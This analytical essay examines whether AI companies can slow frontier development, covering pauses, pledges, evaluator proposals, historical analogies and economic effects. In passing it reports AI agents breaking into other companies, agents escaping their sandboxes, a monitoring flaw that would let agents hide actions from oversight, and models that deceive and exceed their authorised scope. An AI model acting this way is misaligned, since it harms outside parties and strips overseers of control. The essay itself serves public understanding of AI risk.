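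Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because Astra's users were using so much computing power. This is good evidence that the market rewards scale. The evidence that it rewards self-improvement is less direct. Customers don't pay for a model's ability to design its successor, but a company with such a model can release the successor sooner, and Anthropic treats the details of how it does this as a commercial secret.

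The leading company changes often, which puts pressure on them all, because one that stops for two months will probably fall behind. These changes also suggest that a company that falls behind could catch up, so a short pause is less dangerous than its executives may fear.

### Buyers who want obedient tools

Price, reliability and law all discourage racing. A cheap model is good enough for much routine work, and a business has no use for an agent that ignores its instructions. If buyers act as breeders, in Boudry and Friederich's sense, they will probably stop buying systems that misbehave.

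In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists further break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. Most of the victims were outsiders, and customers did not abandon the companies responsible. By September, OpenAI had more demand for Astra than it could serve.

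Liability law could make developers pay for such harm, but only if the victims learn who caused it. Google's model broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Regulation has also slowed in places. In July the European Union postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### A pledge that gave way

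In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. It removed that promise from the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models.

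Competition overrode restraint here, and Anthropic gave competition as the reason. Vinge predicted this kind of behaviour in 1993. Anthropic's reasoning may be sound, since one company's absence would not have stopped the others. But a promise to pause only with a significant lead will seldom apply in a field where the lead changes so often.

### Pauses after the summer's incidents

After the attack on Hugging Face, companies did stop some of their work:

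| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, about seven weeks later |

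Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work in August. The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them) and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found, and training resumed on 1 October.

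OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, had described weaknesses they found in a pilot review. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified the fixes.

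In each of these cases a company held back, but only briefly and after something had gone wrong. The cancelled release is the strongest example of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a finished product at the height of demand. However, its researchers had found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, which would also have made it hard to sell to businesses, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to cancel. These pauses show that a company can stop for days or weeks to repair a specific fault, but they are weak evidence of what it would do if the repair took a year.

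### Amodei's call for slower progress

In July 2026, 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that described "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. They wanted more than emergency stops, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi points out that the statement's supporters and opponents disagree less about speed than their slogans suggest, since most signatories want progress at least as fast as the opponents do and fear only the far greater speed that full self-improvement might bring.

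In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

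He thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. It would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do deceive and cheat, so researchers could use an extra year or two to learn why. He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks do with their supervisors.
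2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, since some forms of coordination between rivals are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time.

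Others rejected a slowdown or doubted that it was possible. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie said that people who think they can control the speed of development are deluding themselves (Das, 2026, *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*).

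### Would outside evaluators be enough?

The answer depends on what each company would do if it could trust its rivals. Suppose a laboratory values the possible outcomes like this, with higher numbers for outcomes it likes better:

| | Rival slows down | Rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Laboratory keeps racing | 2 or 4 | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 2, the laboratory would most like both to slow down, and races only because it fears being left behind. Let $q$ be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing is then the better choice if

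$$3q>2q+(1-q),$$

which means that $q$ must exceed one half. Evaluators can raise $q$ by letting each company know what the other is doing, and that may be all it takes. But if racing alone is worth 4, the laboratory does better by racing whatever its rival does. Evaluators would detect the breach without preventing it, and only a penalty could.

Amodei and Altman describe their companies as being in the first position. The companies' conduct doesn't yet show whether this is true, because a company that expects its rivals to race will race whichever position it is in.

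China makes the calculation harder. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Suppose American companies cut their pace to a fraction $s$ of normal while Chinese companies carry on as before. If the lead is $L$ months, China draws level after $T=L/(1-s)$ months. In that time the Americans make progress that would normally have taken $sT$ months, so the time they gain is

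$$T-sT=L.$$

The slowdown, whether gentle or sharp, gains 6 to 12 months before the lead is gone. That is at most the lower end of the year or two Amodei hopes for, which explains why he combines slower progress with strict export controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. Such controls might lengthen the lead, but they might also persuade China that the slowdown is a competitive manoeuvre.

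The US government has mostly tried to protect the country's lead in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports from June that Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. The same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two latest models. The order restricted who could use the models but did not slow the development of better ones. In September, the United States and China set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a first step towards coordination that puts no limit on either side.

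### What companies have promised since October

At the White House on 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they accepted on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for its internal controls and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance. None of these commitments had fallen due by early December, so none had been broken. Because they concern safeguards, a company could meet them all without slowing down.

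Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had forced the delay, and Amodei still called a full stop "infeasible and undesirable". Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security faults in its own systems.

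This is the clearest case so far of a company choosing restraint over competition, because Anthropic acted alone and before any accident. In February it had argued that such a step would be pointless. The concession is modest, though. Even if all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks, the company would still advance about 1.7 times as far in a year as it used to, assuming it otherwise improved its models 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR's trend lines suggest. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) also notes that smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the delay.

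Amodei has long argued that competition can also raise standards. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the same practices. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, but a single day's rise can't show that investors reward caution. The shares had traded for less than two weeks, in a month when, according to thezvi, the market fell so far that Trump intervened to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive.

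Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research aimed at improving later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this absurdly short. If superintelligence were six generations away, the rule would delay it by 84 days.

At today's pace the rule has even less effect than that. Suppose a new model arrives every three months and makes research 10% faster than its predecessor did. Researchers can still use the predecessor during the 14-day wait, so they lose only about 1.5% of their output over the three months. The rule would matter more if generations became very short. If each model had to help build the next, the wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, which would rule out the several generations within minutes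 that Hendrycks imagined. The rule would barely slow development today, but a longer wait could limit runaway self-improvement.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, had suggested a stricter version in June (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company with the best model would not use it for research on frontier AI, but everyone else could. Howard wrote that the frontier would then by definition not advance. But it would advance as soon as a rival used the model to build a better one, so his proposal would do more to stop one company from extending its lead than to slow the field.

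A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. OpenAI wrote that its September pause had put it at a real disadvantage against competitors, and cited this as a reason for common standards. The proposal contains no numbers and doesn't specify who would enforce it. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and perplexity would help define it.

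Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th token that actually came next, the perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute if everybody uses the same text, but it doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining, such as better tools. Companies held to a limit on perplexity would have a strong reason to improve their systems in ways the measure doesn't capture.

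Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that Altman runs one of the companies that could slow down. This is a fair point, and OpenAI's proposal has not reduced competition so far.

### Gene splicing and germ weapons

Scientists have paused a promising technology before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Berg later recalled that laboratories worldwide had complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for containing the organisms such experiments produced. The US National Institutes of Health turned such rules into official guidelines in 1976.

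Competition soon made the rules harder to keep. In 1977 a team in San Francisco that was racing a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene used a carrier molecule before the institutes had certified it. The team destroyed the material and started again with an approved carrier. Restraint held despite the delay because the institutes funded the research and could withdraw the money.

The comparison with AI fails partly because the moratorium covered only a few specified experiments in a small field that had no products yet. AI companies have many billions in revenue and depend on investors rather than on a public agency. The biologists also knew they could end their pause once they had strains and laboratories that could contain the organisms, while AI researchers have not agreed on an equivalent condition for ending a pause.

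The history of biological weapons shows that competition between states can override promises of restraint when nobody checks them. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned them for all its members but provided for no inspections. The treaty seemed to have ended the competition, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

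A large AI programme would be harder to hide, because satellite images can show a data centre that uses as much power as a city, although they can't reveal better algorithms. The United States could also give up biological weapons easily, because it already had nuclear weapons and could not sell biological ones. AI offers both military power and profit, so both older cases probably make restraint look easier than it will be.

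### How much work firms have handed over

Even if nobody slows frontier AI development, AI can replace workers only as fast as employers adopt it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports from Census data that 22% of all US firms used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier.

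Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find no widespread displacement of workers, but in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% below that of their peers. Employers may be replacing beginners first, since beginners get the well-specified tasks that AI does best. Hiring slowdowns with other causes also affect young people first, so AI may not account for the whole gap.

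Machines have taken over more of the work in programming than in any other field, but output has grown much less than the amount of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. If AI made the steps it helps with 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% gain would mean that those steps had taken up about 36% of the work. The rest is deciding what to build, reviewing it and getting people to use it.

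Machine-written code can also create work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted the coding assistant Cursor with similar ones that did not. The adopters added far more code at first, but the gain faded after about two months. Their code stayed more complicated and triggered more warnings from automatic checks, and both slowed later development. The study predates the agents of 2026, which may write cleaner code and can review some of it themselves.

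These findings support economists who expect human and machine work to stay complementary. If a product needs both code and review, cheaper code makes a good reviewer more valuable, because each hour of her time completes more products. Their favourite example is radiology. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Deena Mousa (2025) reported in the magazine Works in Progress that the number of American training posts had since reached a record and that average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images, and rules on liability and insurance keep a person in charge of many readings.

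The case is strong for now, but it depends on there being some necessary task that machines cannot do well. Automation raises the value of tasks such as reviewing code and talking to patients only as long as machines cannot do them well. After that, it no longer protects the people who do them, except where customers or the law insist on a person.

### Keeping a job while income moves elsewhere

The economist Pascual Restrepo examines that later stage in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. Some tasks are bottlenecks, without which growth would stall, and others are accessory, such as hospitality or live performance. As computing power grows, computers take over every bottleneck. People may keep some accessory work because computers are more useful elsewhere.

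In the long run output depends on the sum of what machines and people can do. In a simplified version,

$$Y=C+\alpha L,$$

where $C$ is computing power, $L$ is the number of workers and $\alpha$ is the computing power it would take to replace one of them. A worker then earns $\alpha$, because no employer will pay more for a person than for the computer that could do the same job. Suppose that replacing all workers would take 100 units:

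| Computing power | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 1% |

Everyone still has a job, and nobody earns less than before. But almost all income goes to the owners of computers, and the economy would barely shrink if people stopped working.

How much people earn in such a world depends on how much computing power it takes to replace them. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 performs about as many operations as a brain. At $33,000 for the chip and five years of electricity, it costs about 75 cents an hour, or $1,500 for a working year of 2,000 hours. If matching a brain takes a hundred times as much computing power, the annual cost is $150,000. Neither figure is a forecast, because a chip that could do anyone's job would sell for far more than today's price. But they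 show that Restrepo's result allows both comfortable and starvation wages. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing power needed ($\alpha$) over time, and wages with it, unless each unit of computing power became more valuable to compensate.

### Gradual disempowerment

A falling share of income might not matter much if people kept control of the institutions that distribute it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people might lose that control too, even without a sudden leap in AI ability or an AI system that seeks power.

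The argument starts with why economies, cultures and states serve people. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass them on. A government that neglects its citizens usually ends up poorer and weaker than one that educates them.

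If AI does the work, this dependence disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as some oil-funded states already show. An army of machines also removes the risk that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. The losses reinforce each other, because people with less income have less influence on politics, and a government that needs them less will do less to protect their income. At each step, a firm or ministry that keeps people in charge does worse than one that doesn't, so competition keeps the process going even if everyone dislikes where it leads.

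Critics reply that people can own the machines. Pensioners do no paid work, yet they draw an income and vote in large numbers. Norway gets part of its income from oil and remains a democracy. If AI systems faithfully serve their users, they could also warn each citizen when her interests are under threat.

Kulveit's later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), argues that such replies often move the problem somewhere else. Critics rely on the state to protect people's income, and on citizens with economic power to keep the state honest. His objection is good where both protections depend on people being needed. It is weaker against ownership, because people can keep their property long after they stop being useful if courts enforce their rights. Norway's example supports both sides, since its democracy was strong before it found oil, and it still needs its people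 for nearly everything else.

The dispute has reached the companies. Thezvi describes a November debate over "handoverism", the charge that Anthropic's plan amounts to eventually handing power to AI systems, and Amodei's long reply. In its proposal of 30 November, OpenAI concedes part of the argument by warning that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Faithful AI advisers may therefore not be enough if people can't understand their advice well enough to judge it.

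The US government's dependence on people who earn money is one part of the mechanism that is easy to monitor. Income and payroll taxes on individuals still bring in more than four-fifths of its revenue. If that share fell steadily while taxes on AI companies rose, the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have begun to weaken.
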